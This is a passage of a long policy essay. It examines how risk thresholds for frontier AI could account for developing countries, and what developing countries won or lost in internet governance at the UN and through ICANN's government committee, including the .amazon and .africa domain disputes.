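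AI developers have not usually explained where they stand in this range. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety documents, gave one developer a score of zero on justifying departures from other industries' norms.

Weighing costs against benefits is more systematic, but the analyst has to put a value on both. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators estimated the benefits of an activity from company revenue, and they doubt this would work for AI because revenue misses things like scientific advances. Revenue would also undercount the benefits to poor users. A nurse in a rural clinic who gets good advice from a free chatbot adds almost nothing to the developer's revenue, even if the advice saves a patient's life.

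Weighing the cost of safeguards against their benefit also requires a value judgement. In many industries, operators must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. For a frontier model, the developer pays for the safeguards, but much of the benefit may go to people abroad. An accountant can estimate both amounts, but someone still has to decide how much the benefit to people abroad should count.

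### The baseline and the safety margin

Most AI companies limit marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. Koessler and colleagues generally favour this approach where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, provided companies state the increase in absolute terms. For example, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

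However, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies use different baselines for comparison: human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk climbs while each step looks small.

Suppose, for example, that the yearly chance of a major attack is 1%, and a rule lets each new model add at most 0.2 percentage points to the risk from the models already on sale. After ten releases the chance could be 3% without any company having broken the rule. If the rule instead limited the total increase since 2021 to 0.2 points, the first release could use up the whole allowance.

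OpenAI's biological threshold does use a fixed baseline. It compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The experiment is clean, but many people had nothing like unlimited access in 2021, and the model could help them more than the experiment measures. The baseline can still shift through the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards after a rival's release. OpenAI must announce any such change, stay more protective than the rival, and not meaningfully raise overall risk.

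A safety margin is the room a developer leaves for error. Suppose an uplift study finds that a model raises volunteers' success rate by 15 percentage points, with a plausible range of 5 to 25, and the threshold is 20. A company that acts on the central estimate would release the model, while one that acts on the top of the range would add safeguards first. A larger study would narrow the range, but each company would still have to choose which estimate to act on.

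The size of the safety margin depends on which mistake seems worse, holding back a safe model or releasing a dangerous one. OpenAI has sometimes been cautious, treating models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. False alarms lose the developer sales and delay useful tools for everyone, whereas a missed danger can hurt people who never used the model. False alarms affect the developer more directly, which is a reason not to let it set the margin alone.

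### The same capability in two health systems

The numbers in this example are invented. Someone uses a model to make a pathogen and infects ten people in Country A and ten in Country B. In both countries, infections double every five days until doctors detect the outbreak. Isolation then stops it.

Doctors in Country A detect the disease after 20 days. By then, infections have doubled four times, so 160 people have caught it. Good hospitals keep the death rate to 2%, so about three people die.

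Country B has fewer laboratories, so detection takes 40 days. By then, infections have doubled eight times, to 2,560. With little oxygen and few intensive-care beds, 5% of those infected die, or 128 people. The death toll is 40 times higher because the delay multiplies it by 16 and the poorer treatment by 2.5.

The model would get the same capability test score in both countries, but only Country B's outbreak kills more than fifty people. If a regulator tolerated a 1-in-100 yearly chance of such an attack in Country A and wanted no more expected deaths in Country B, it could tolerate only a 1-in-4,000 chance there.

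Choosing which health system a global threshold should assume is a value judgement that epidemiologists can't settle by estimating detection times and death rates. The developer's home country, the world average and the weakest health system would each give a different limit. Other industries have made similar choices. Koessler and colleagues note that American nuclear rules count people within one mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for societal risk, and that oil and gas facilities face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. They think the area for AI may have to be unlimited, because companies sell their models worldwide and harm can occur anywhere.

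If regulators followed the oil and gas precedent, they would set AI limits with the weakest health systems in mind. There are two reasons to be cautious about doing so. Attackers may be more likely to strike rich countries, which would offset some of the difference in deaths. A strict limit could also delay models that would help Country B's doctors detect outbreaks sooner. Country B's government might reasonably prefer to take the risk, but its people have a strong claim to make that decision.

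### Model risks and deployment risks

All the thresholds so far concern what a model can do. Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) that this focus misses much of the danger. She calls abilities such as deception, hacking and help with biological weapons "model risks". "Deployment risks" arise when institutions use a system. Her examples include a credit-scoring system that shuts out informal workers, a welfare system that offers no appeal, and a medical translator that fails in a language nobody tested.

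A model can pass every frontier test and still cause harm of this kind, because the tests do not cover the institutions around it. Orembo adds that safety frameworks tend to assume working courts, a data protection authority with real powers, reliable electricity and an active press. A transparency report can be useful where a journalist or regulator will act on it, but it may change nothing elsewhere.

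The numerical definitions support her argument in one respect. She reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI pointed to systems that had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. If such an error killed one patient in each of 1,000 clinics over a year, it would kill far more than fifty people, but a lawyer could argue that each death was a separate incident, in which case none would reach the limit in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable also tends to exclude harm that builds up slowly and could, in principle, be remedied.

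A good reply is that catastrophic risks need their own rules. Koessler and colleagues, writing two years before Orembo, suggested that risk thresholds for frontier developers make most sense where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream developer could be held responsible. A health ministry can test a translation tool in local languages, correct it or stop using it, but nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. OpenAI likewise says that it addresses many harms below its severity bar in other ways. A single list that ran from biased credit scores to pandemics might well draw attention away from the pandemics.

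The reply justifies separate rules, and Orembo calls the frontier concerns legitimate. But it relies on someone downstream who can catch the lesser harms, and she argues that many countries lack this capacity. It also does not justify ignoring local conditions when assessing catastrophic risks. In the outbreak example, the conditions that Orembo wants evaluators to study accounted for the difference between three deaths and 128.

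### What people in different countries prefer

If tolerated risk is partly a matter of values, researchers can ask people about theirs. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. They showed people pairs of invented regulatory proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

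Overall, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first, about four times the gap on either of the other questions. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, somewhat weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China, the difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

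Countries differed more over who should be in charge. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments to companies. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people may be more open to private rules where the state is less equipped to regulate. Respondents in Brazil, India and South Africa favoured international rules, as did the British and the Germans. The Chinese preferred national rules, and Americans were undecided.

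Across the sample, people with high incomes, higher education and professional jobs had a weaker preference for putting safety first than others did. Diplomats and officials mostly come from that group, which complicates governments' claims to speak for their citizens.

The survey covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, but did not ask what probability of disaster people would accept. A larger poll by the research firm Public First, covering more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria, did not ask this either. According to GZERO Media (2026), slightly more than one in three respondents named AI as one of their main worries for the next five years. Such worry is a poor guide to how much risk people would accept, because they can worry about a technology and still want it.

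In an Australian survey reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), half of 933 respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and 94% wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.

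These answers suggest that the Australian public would set a much stricter limit than the industry's forecasts imply. Noetel cites AI researchers and company chiefs who put the risk of catastrophe between 2% and 25%. But Australians are rich and already live long lives, so people in Sierra Leone might weigh twenty extra years of life, or a ten-year wait for better medicine, differently. The cross-national surveys give some reason to expect a difference in degree, since the preference for safety was weaker in India than in Britain. But a negotiator from Freetown or Nairobi would need to propose a specific probability, which these surveys can't provide.

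## What did developing countries gain by taking internet governance to the United Nations?

A negotiator who proposes a risk threshold also needs a body that can adopt it. Developing countries that wanted a say over the internet took their case to the United Nations, where every state has a vote and they form the majority. After more than twenty years, they have a permanent forum for discussion there but no share in decisions about the internet's core systems. The US government gave up its special power over the domain name system in 2016, but only on the condition that no group of governments would take it over.

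### American control of the root

The main grievance concerned the root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .ke. To find a Kenyan website, a computer may first have to query a root server, which uses this list to direct it to the servers for .ke. If the organisation that runs .ke moves to new servers and nobody updates the list, Kenyan addresses stop working.

Until 2016, an update took three steps. ICANN checked the request, under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, authorised the change. Verisign, an American company, then edited the list and distributed it. Kenya therefore needed the US government's approval to change its own entry and had no say over any other country's.

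In practice, the NTIA mostly checked that ICANN had followed its procedures, and it apparently never used its position to cut a country off. But a government moving its tax office and banks online had reason to wonder what a later US administration might do during a war or a sanctions dispute. Even governments that trusted Washington could object to one state having this power over a network they all used.

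In his 2014 essay *Global Internet governance*, the Indian activist Parminder Jeet Singh describes a second complaint, about money. Most online content was in rich countries, chiefly the United States, so internet providers in developing countries had to pay for traffic in both directions. Under the international telephone system, by contrast, rich countries had subsidised poorer countries' networks.

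### Geneva and Tunis

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Rich countries had wanted it to promote digital opportunities. Singh recalls that they had pushed for the ITU to organise it because they preferred the agency's technocratic approach to the politics of UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. But Brazil, China, India, South Africa and others used the summit to demand that an intergovernmental body take over oversight of the root from the United States.

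Governments could not agree on internet governance in Geneva, so they asked the UN secretary-general to set up a working group. According to the Working Group on Internet Governance's *Background Report* (2005), the group's 40 members came from governments, companies and civil society, and took part as equals in a personal capacity. The group received 182 written comments from 105 contributors. Its members recognised that "full involvement of all stakeholders" need not give every stakeholder the same role in preparing, making and carrying out decisions. Governments and companies could therefore both endorse the phrase while disagreeing about who should decide.

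The group agreed that no single government should have a pre-eminent role, but not on what should replace American oversight. Its final report offered four models:

- A Global Internet Council, made up of governments and linked to the UN, would take over the Commerce Department's role, and ICANN would answer to it.
- There would be no new oversight body, though the GAC, ICANN's committee of governments, might become stronger. A new forum would host discussion.
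- An International Internet Council would handle policy questions that affected national interests, including those within ICANN's field.
- Three bodies would divide the work. Governments would lead one on public policy, the private sector would run a reformed and international ICANN under government oversight, and everyone could debate in a forum.

In June 2005, the NTIA announced that the United States would keep its role in authorising changes to the root. The European Union then proposed a new arrangement, which left the United States nearly isolated, but it did not change its position.

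The compromise in Tunis left the contract in place. Governments agreed that no country should interfere in decisions about another's country-code domain. They declared in the Tunis Agenda, the summit's main text on the subject, that all governments should have "an equal role and responsibility" for international internet governance. They also promised "enhanced cooperation", which would let governments carry out their roles in international internet policy on an equal footing. This cooperation excluded day-to-day technical work that did not affect policy.

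The negotiators did not specify a body, membership or voting rule for enhanced cooperation. Many developing countries took it to mean a new intergovernmental process, while the United States and the technical organisations could say that existing bodies were already cooperating more closely. Everyone could accept such an ambiguous text, but it was later hard to prove that anyone had broken the promise.

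Governments also created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting open to officials, companies, engineers and civil society. The Forum could discuss any public policy issue and make recommendations where appropriate, but it had no power over ICANN or anyone else. Singh writes that developing countries pushed for the Forum and that the US and its allies strongly resisted even this.

The Americans had the stronger bargaining position because they would keep the contract if the talks failed. Developing countries and their allies outnumbered them, but their main alternative to an agreement was to build a separate root, which could have split the internet and cut their own citizens off from parts of it.

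### India's committee and the Dubai treaty

Enhanced cooperation was supposed to start in 2006, but little happened for several years. Developing countries also had trouble agreeing on a position within their own governments. According to Singh, foreign ministries saw internet governance as a contest over power, while information technology ministries, which worked with ICANN and the regional registries to get their countries online, mostly saw it as a technical subject. The two ministries sometimes took different positions at international meetings.

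The campaign revived at a UN commission that reviewed progress since the summit. Developing countries persuaded the secretary-general to hold consultations, and in December 2010 India, Brazil and South Africa jointly asked for an intergovernmental platform under the UN to complement the Forum. Officials from the three countries met activists in Rio de Janeiro the next year and recommended a new UN body.

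In October 2011, India gave the General Assembly a detailed proposal for a Committee for Internet-Related Policies. Fifty governments would meet for two weeks a year in Geneva and report to the Assembly, with advisory groups for companies, civil society and the technical community. The committee would develop international policy and oversee the bodies that kept the internet running.

India presented the plan in its own name, and the Assembly never set up the committee. Singh blames a campaign inside India, led by the local representative of an American telecommunications company, that united businesses and civil society groups against the plan. He was close to these events as the head of an Indian group that argued for developing countries' positions, and he says little about the critics' reasons. One serious objection was that the committee would have let governments that censor the internet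 help supervise the engineers who run it. By 2015, India's government was publicly backing the multistakeholder model.

The next attempt came in December 2012, when the ITU held a conference in Dubai to revise its telecommunications regulations, a treaty dating from 1988. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the rules to cover the internet, and many African governments wanted a guaranteed right of access to international telecommunications. The United States and its allies opposed any role for the ITU in running the internet.

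Negotiators kept the word "internet" out of the treaty and put it in a separate, non-binding resolution, but the Americans still refused to sign. According to Singh, most European governments had been ready to sign but reluctantly followed Washington. The American objections were less flimsy than Singh thinks, because the new articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages could have given governments an excuse to filter content, even though the treaty did not mention content control.

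Eighty-nine states signed the treaty in Dubai, and 55 did not. India, Kenya and the Philippines were among the 55, so developing countries were not united. The treaty also bound only the states that joined it, and most of the large internet companies were based in countries that had not signed. Supporters had the majority they needed to pass the text, but they gained no new power over the internet.

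Meanwhile, the General Assembly asked for a working group on enhanced cooperation. Governments held 22 seats, and companies, civil society, technical experts and international organisations shared another 20. The group finished in 2014 without agreed recommendations. In December 2015, the Assembly requested a second group as part of its ten-year review of the summit. That group also finished without agreed recommendations, in early 2018.

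Some members of both groups wanted a new UN mechanism, and others thought the existing organisations were enough. Each group needed consensus, so members satisfied with the current system could keep it by withholding agreement.

### Why the United States gave up its role

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to reveal the scale of American surveillance, which included spying on Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, and the country's state oil company. Although the disclosures did not concern the root zone, a public list of little use for reading anyone's messages, they badly damaged the argument that the United States was a neutral guardian of the internet.

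That September, Rousseff cancelled a state visit to Washington and used a speech at the UN to call for new international rules. In October, the heads of ICANN, the IETF, the five regional registries and other technical bodies met in Montevideo. They called for ICANN to become more global, with all governments and other stakeholders taking part as equals. ICANN's chief executive then met Rousseff, and they agreed to hold a global conference in Brazil, which became NETmundial.

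On 14 March 2014, about six weeks before the conference, the NTIA announced that it intended to end its oversight. *Governing the Net* (2015), a post on the site of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry, lists the NTIA's main conditions. ICANN had to bring together the "global multi-stakeholder community" to write a plan, the plan had to keep the system secure and stable, and neither governments nor an intergovernmental organisation could take over the NTIA's role. Three technical communities, responsible for domain names, internet addresses and protocols, then drafted the plan. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, and ICANN has since managed the root without US approval for each change.

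The terms ruled out India's proposed committee and three of the four models the working group put forward in 2005. The outcome was closest to the remaining model. There was no new oversight body, but there was a forum for discussion and a somewhat stronger GAC (see the next section). ICANN stayed in California under American law.

Milton Mueller, an American scholar of internet governance, credits the technical organisations more than the UN campaign with ending US control. He wrote after Montevideo that the core internet institutions had abandoned the US government. He also stresses that Washington had planned since 1998 to move domain name management to the private sector, so the 2016 handover completed an old policy. He argues that American control had encouraged other states to demand control, and that ending it weakened their case.

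APNIC also points to changes in ICANN. At the time of the summit, ICANN lacked money and was far from ready to work without government oversight. Over the next decade, its net assets grew fifty-fold. The post concludes that the multistakeholder model works well, a view one would expect from a registry that belongs to it. Still, the financial change is relevant because giving up the contract would have been riskier in 2005 than in 2014.

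Singh is much more critical, arguing that ICANN and its American allies captured NETmundial, where he says representatives of Cisco and Disney read out wording to the drafters. Moving the talks on oversight to ICANN's own community took them away from a more representative meeting. He also correctly predicted that the US government would abolish its oversight rather than transfer it to a global body.

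His criticism of NETmundial goes too far when he writes that the meeting addressed none of the concerns Snowden had raised, because its final statement did criticise mass surveillance. The statement also asked for those outside ICANN's community to take part in the transition. These were only recommendations, though, and India and Russia were among the governments that did not endorse the statement.

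Pressure from developing countries probably affected when the United States gave up control more than the terms on which it did so. In 2005, nearly every other government had opposed American control, but the United States did not change its position. By 2014, the surveillance scandal had made that position politically harder to maintain, the technical organisations no longer supported it, and Brazil had arranged a conference at which the United States would have had to defend it. Brazil played a substantial part, building on a decade of argument at the UN. But the United States could still set the conditions, and it used them to exclude what most of the campaigners had wanted.

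### The December 2025 review

The General Assembly reviewed the summit again in 2025, with the ambassadors of Kenya and Albania leading the talks. Iraq presented the Group of 77's position in October. The group's *General comments by the delegation of the Republic of Iraq* (2025) called enhanced cooperation "unfinished business" and said policy authority over the internet "rests with States". The group also proposed detailed amendments to the draft, which UN DESA, the UN department that hosts the Forum's secretariat, put online. In one, it said others had "blocked" any progress on enhanced cooperation for twenty years.

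Governments adopted the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) by consensus on 17 December. The table compares the G77's main requests with the result.

| What the G77 wanted | What it received |
|---|---|
| Enhanced cooperation that would let governments handle internet policy on an equal footing | The old promise repeated, with no new body or procedure |
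| A segment of the Forum for dialogue among governments | A "dialogue among Governments", with all stakeholders taking part |
| A proposal for a UN fund for digital capacity in developing countries | A task force on finance |
| "Common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that richer countries should do more towards shared goals | No mention |
| Another full review in 2030 | A full review in 2035 |
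| AI fellowships for officials and AI research programmes | A request to UN agencies to establish both |

Diplomats fought closely over the wording of the request for a government segment. A draft of 13 December (UN DESA, 2025) proposed "establishing a segment" for governments that other participants could attend. The text adopted four days later replaced the segment with a dialogue, which can be a single session. A segment could have become a fixed part of the Forum's programme, with its own agenda and officials.

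Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), a transcript of the adoption meeting, records that the G77 regretted this change and complained that the last stage of the talks had lacked transparency. Iran objected that the text treated the Forum as a substitute for enhanced cooperation, when the two were meant to complement each other. India also wanted clearer recognition of the primary role of states, but it welcomed the permanent Forum and called the outcome "important, if limited, gains for the global south".

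The United States did not call for a vote, but it stated "serious reservations" about any standard that would legitimise international governance of the internet, and it dissociated itself from language that conflicted with its position. So even the promise that governments repeated in 2025 lacked the full support of the United States, where ICANN is based.

Other governments and activists also had reasons to be wary of the G77's demands. In its amendments, the group asserted each state's right to set national rules for internet use and marked as disputed a sentence rejecting "state-controlled" internet architectures. A citizen whose government shuts down the network during elections might prefer an imperfect ICANN to giving that government more power.

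### A permanent Forum on uncertain money

The clearest institutional result of the review was the Forum's new status as a permanent UN forum with a continuing secretariat. The General Assembly had previously renewed it for limited periods, most recently for ten years. Governments have also asked for "appropriate staffing and resources" for it. Developing countries had fought for the Forum in Tunis, but the G77 withheld its agreement on permanence during the review talks. By 2025, some developing countries thought the Forum gave others a reason to refuse anything stronger.

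Before the review, the secretariat relied on voluntary contributions. *The IGF funding ledger and the shape of the programme*, an analysis by the trade publication BTW Media, puts contributions in 2025 at $2.42 million and spending at $1.90 million. Host countries separately pay most of the cost of the annual meetings. The largest donors over the Forum's lifetime are Finland, the European Commission and ICANN, in that order, and none of the top seven is the government of a developing country.

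BTW Media finds no proof that donors buy conclusions, and points to safeguards such as public consultation and the number of contributors. But a lack of money limits the Forum's programme. In 2025, participants wanted more year-round working groups than the secretariat could support, so the Forum ran four. ICANN's board authorised another $1 million in May 2026, subject to terms, and wanted it spent only on the secretariat, not on a proposed advocacy role. The restriction is reasonable for a donor with a narrow mission, but it gives ICANN, which the Forum often discusses, some influence over what the Forum can do.

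The UN estimated that the 2025 decision would require $1.27 million for UN DESA, including six posts. This is about two thirds of what the Forum spent in 2025. UN officials warned that the funding depended on the UN having enough cash. After an expert meeting in April, the Internet Governance Forum (2026) reported that the regular UN budwould probably cover only part of the costs and that most of the money would still come from other sources. The experts also suggested adapting existing sessions for the government dialogue instead of creating a new track.

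The Forum will next meet in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to the Association for Progressive Communications' *Internet Governance Forum 2026*. CircleID's *The First Casualty*, an opinion article, already criticises budget cuts that it says will exclude people with disabilities.

### Votes in the wrong place

Of the four levels of influence, the UN route secured presence most firmly. Any government can attend the Forum, and governments no longer have to fight for its renewal. But the gain is modest, because governments could already join ICANN's GAC and their engineers could already take part in the IETF.

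Developing countries gained a weaker voice than it appears. A Kenyan official can criticise ICANN or an American company in front of thousands of people at the Forum, but neither has to reply or explain why it will not change course. The working groups on enhanced cooperation came closer to giving developing countries a real voice, since opponents had to respond to their proposals, though usually by rejecting them.

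Developing countries had votes at the UN, where the G77 alone makes up more than two thirds of the General Assembly. They could probably have created India's committee over American objections if they had agreed among themselves. But the committee would have had no legal authority over ICANN, which was bound by a contract with the US government and by Californian law. In Dubai, they used their votes to pass a treaty, but the states they most wanted to bind could stay out.

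Developing countries gained no control over the root. The summit did strengthen the principle that each country should make decisions about its own country-code domain. These domains became one of the few areas where developing countries gained lasting authority, though mostly through work outside the UN.

Singh suggested that large developing countries set up their own platform for cooperation on internet policy, which could threaten American companies' free access to their markets. He thought this would influence the US government more than another debate at the UN. In 2013, however, Brazil's main leverage was its ability to give or withhold political support, rather than market access, because ICANN needed a respected democracy outside the rich world to back its reforms.

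## How much did the right to object count for inside ICANN?

Governments that failed to win oversight of ICANN through the UN could still influence it through its Governmental Advisory Committee. The committee's advice mattered most when companies applied to run new domain endings. In 2013, Brazil, Peru and their neighbours used it to stop Amazon, the American retailer, from getting .amazon, but the company got the name in 2019.

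### What the board must do with government advice

The GAC can raise any public policy concern with ICANN's board. In March 2019, for instance, it gave advice on data protection law and public records of domain ownership (ICANN, *Board Activities and Meetings*, 2019). The board must take such advice into account and explain any decision not to follow it.

Consensus advice from governments is stronger than their other advice. Under ICANN's bylaws, advice counts as consensus when governments reach general agreement and none of them formally objects, so a single government can prevent consensus by objecting.

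Since October 2016, when US oversight ended, the board has needed a 60% vote to reject consensus advice from the Governmental Advisory Committee. The board has 16 voting directors, so a rejection takes ten votes, one more than the simple majority of the full board that would have been enough under the old rules. After a rejection, the board and the committee must look for a solution both can accept, but if they find none, the board's decision stands.

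Governments had to accept limits in exchange. The GAC may still decide matters by majority vote, but advice it adopts over a member's objection doesn't get the 60% protection. It must also give a written rationale for its advice. The 2016 reform created the "Empowered Community", five groups inside ICANN, including the GAC, that can together overturn some board decisions and remove directors. If the other groups challenge a decision that the board based on GAC consensus advice, the GAC cannot vote on the challenge.

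Brazil and France were among the governments that opposed these terms, but there was a decent argument for them. In 2012, Saudi Arabia's telecoms regulator had asked ICANN to refuse .gay, and under majority voting a large enough bloc of governments could have turned requests like that into formal advice. Taylor (2017), in *ICANN See Clearly Now*, an undergraduate thesis on the organisation's history, concludes that familiarity with the existing arrangements kept the changes of 2016 as small as possible, and one extra vote on the board fits that description.

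### The objection to .amazon

In April 2012, Amazon's Luxembourg subsidiary applied for .amazon and its Chinese and Japanese equivalents. ICANN's rulebook for the round, the Applicant Guidebook, barred applications for country names and required applicants for the name of a province, capital city or continent to have support from the governments concerned. The Amazon is a river and a forest that eight countries share, so it fell into none of these categories and an application for .amazon didn't need government support. An application for .amazonas would have needed it, because Brazil has a state called Amazonas.

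Amazon's application scored 41 out of 41 points in ICANN's initial review, according to the International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration* (2017), the ruling that later revived the application. But in November 2012 Brazil and Peru sent an "early warning", a notice that a government has concerns. Bolivia, Ecuador and Guyana endorsed it, according to ICANN's *Consideration of Amazon Corporation's Proposal on ACTO Member States Continuing Concerns* (2019). All five countries belong to the eight-member Amazon Cooperation Treaty Organization (ACTO).

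Brazil and Peru argued that if a private company held the name, nobody could use it to protect and publicise the forest or to bring together websites about the people who live there. They added that it matched part of ACTO's English name and that no government in the region had agreed to the application.

An independent objector, whom ICANN appoints to challenge applications in the public interest, made nearly the same case in 2013. Luca Radicati, the expert who heard it, rejected it in January 2014. Amazon had used its name in the region for almost twenty years, and he saw no evidence that this had harmed anyone. He also noted that nobody from the region had applied for the domain, and suggested .amazonia for anyone there who wanted one. His reasoning on harm was careful, but he did not know that Brazil and Peru were still objecting.

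They had already won in the GAC. The United States had resisted blocking the name, but shortly before the committee met in Durban in July 2013, it announced that it would stay neutral on .amazon and several other disputed names. It still rejected the idea that governments had a right to such names. With the United States neutral, the GAC advised by consensus that the applications should not proceed, but gave no reasons. The board accepted the advice in May 2014 and refused the applications.

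BTW Media points out that the refusal was in practice a veto, because the board treated the governments' agreement as sufficient. On the report's scale of influence, this put the Amazon countries above voice and close to a vote. But their position depended on the United States staying silent and the board continuing to defer. Governments also rarely used the power. Fewer than 20 of the more than 1,900 applications in the round drew GAC advice.

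### How the company got the name

Amazon took ICANN to an independent review, and in July 2017 the panel ruled in its favour by two votes to one. Under the Guidebook, the board had to treat consensus advice from the GAC as a strong presumption against an application. The panel found that the board had treated it as conclusive, without checking whether a sound public policy reason lay behind it. The board had to explain its decision, even though the rules of the time did not require the GAC to explain its advice, and the panel could not find a good reason for the decision in the record. It also criticised the GAC for refusing to let Amazon submit a written statement. ICANN had to pay about $320,000 for the proceedings.

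The panel that heard Amazon's appeal recommended that the board look at the applications again and decide for itself whether there were good public policy reasons to refuse them. Domain Incite's trade press article *Governments slammed for overreach as Amazon wins gTLD appeal* presented the ruling as a rebuke to governments, but it did not award Amazon the name, and the board could still have refused the applications. In October 2017 the board asked the GAC for more information.

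The papers of ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee show that Brazil and Peru had circulated a draft of new advice before the committee met in Abu Dhabi. The full committee then advised the board to keep facilitating negotiations between the eight countries and the company toward a solution that would "allow for the use of .amazon as a top level domain name". The following March, the committee replied to the board's question that it had nothing to add.

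The objection lost its force at this step. In 2013, the GAC had told the board to refuse the name. Now it told the board to host talks, with the stated aim of bringing the name into use. If the GAC had repeated its objection and given reasons, the board would have needed ten votes to go ahead. But repeating the objection would have required every government in the room, including the American one, to stay silent. Instead, the board was able to approve the applications in May 2019 while saying it had followed the GAC's advice, so it never had to hold a 60% vote.

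Ecuador set out the countries' position in the talks in a letter of March 2019. Amazon would control commercial names such as books.amazon and kindle.amazon, each country would reserve names that mattered to its sovereignty and culture, and the eight governments would sit on a committee where they could object to new names. Amazon offered a joint steering committee too, but ACTO complained that this committee could only make suggestions. ACTO also thought Amazon's definition of the region's culture and heritage was far too narrow, since it left out the names of towns, rivers, dishes, animals and plants.

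Delay favored Amazon after October 2018, when the board removed the applications' "Will Not Proceed" status. From then on, if the two sides failed to agree, the company would probably get the name. ACTO asked the board to reconsider and lost. A meeting planned for Bolivia that November did not take place as scheduled, and later sessions also fell through. In March 2019, the board allowed four more weeks, with an extension only if both sides asked for one, which Amazon had little reason to do.

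The company also had a fair complaint, since it had followed published rules, held trademarks on the name in more than 170 countries, and waited seven years. ICANN could not easily have told other applicants that the Guidebook applied except when enough governments disliked the result. The countries replied that the same Guidebook allowed the GAC to oppose applications, so the objection followed the rules too.

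Amazon signed its contract for .amazon on 19 December 2019, and the domain entered the root in 2020. According to BTW Media, the contract includes the company's commitments to the Amazon countries, so ICANN can enforce them. The eight governments and ACTO each get one name under .amazon for non-commercial use, and Amazon must block up to 1,500 culturally important names. The company would have had little reason to make these concessions without the objection. The countries were heard, but they did not get the share in running the domain that they had asked for.

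The case could have ended sooner if the applicant had been less determined. Patagonia, the American clothing company, withdrew its application for .patagonia in 2013 after Argentina and Chile objected.

The governments also may not have spoken for the region's people. After the 2017 ruling, the civil society network Best Bits published a statement from some of these people, *We, the people in the Amazon, would like you to stop talking*. They complained that in all those years nobody had asked them what they wanted.

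### Why the African Union kept .africa

The African Union Commission wanted a .africa domain and held a tender to find an operator. It chose a South African non-profit, now called ZA Central Registry, and endorsed its application in ICANN's 2012 application round. DotConnectAfrica Trust applied for the same name, relying partly on a letter of support that the Commission had given it in 2009 and withdrawn the next year.

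In April 2013, the GAC advised by consensus against DotConnectAfrica's rival application, and the board accepted the advice. DotConnectAfrica sought an independent review and won in July 2015, when the panel found that the board had broken ICANN's own rules in how it acted on the governments' advice. Domaining Africa describes the result as a precedent for Amazon's victory two years later.

The GAC's objection did not hold in this case either. The African Union won because of another rule. The Guidebook protected the names of continents, so an applicant for .africa needed support from at least 60% of Africa's governments, with no more than one objecting in writing. ICANN accepted the African Union's endorsement of ZA Central Registry as meeting this requirement. The rival's application failed when ICANN returned to it, because the rival could not show the same support.

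DotConnectAfrica, a rival applicant for .africa, sued in California, and in April 2016 a federal court temporarily stopped ICANN from awarding the name. In February 2017 a state court declined to block the award, and .africa entered the root zone within days. DotConnectAfrica's remaining claims failed in 2019.

| | .amazon | .africa |
|---|---|---|
| Regional position | Eight governments jointly opposed the company | The African Union backed one applicant |
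| Operator the region had chosen | None | ZA Central Registry, by tender |
| Rule for the name | No government's approval needed | Support from 60% of Africa's governments |
| GAC's advice in 2013 | Refuse the company | Refuse the rival |
| Review panel | For the company, 2017 | For the rival, 2015 |
| Outcome | The company runs the domain | The African Union's choice runs the domain |

Having an agreed operator explains more of the difference than regional unity does. The Amazon countries also issued joint statements for years, and their final position was fairly detailed. But the African Union could ask ICANN to approve a specific application, while the Amazon countries could only ask it to stop one or attach conditions. Without an operator, African governments could have kept .africa from the rival applicant, but the domain would not have been created.

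The rule for geographic names probably mattered most, because it determined what happened if governments and an applicant failed to agree. No applicant could have .africa without African support, so African governments could block a rival applicant just by declining to support it. Amazon, by contrast, could have .amazon unless someone stopped it, so the eight countries had to keep 16 directors and every other government on their side for years.

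Governments had helped shape that rule before anyone applied. While ICANN was drafting the Guidebook, the GAC raised more than 80 issues, and the results included protections for geographic names. ICANN cites this history to defend its .amazon decision, arguing that governments had already had their chance to say which names needed protection. That defence is reasonable, but it assumes that Peru or Guyana could have foreseen in 2010 that someone would apply for the English name of their forest. Calandro and colleagues found that few African governments dealt with ICANN directly, which left many badly placed to follow the drafting.

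The African Union came close to controlling only one domain, .africa. It chose the operator, and under the Guidebook nobody could have the name without wide African support. But ICANN still writes the contract and sets the policies the operator must follow.

### Who applied for new domains

An objection can at most stop or change somebody else's plan. It matters who applies to run a domain, because running one gives an organisation more than an objection can, including a role in ICANN's policy-making. Companies that operate generic domains (those not assigned to a country) form a group that appoints members to the council in charge of policy for those domains. The council's parent body helps choose ICANN's board.

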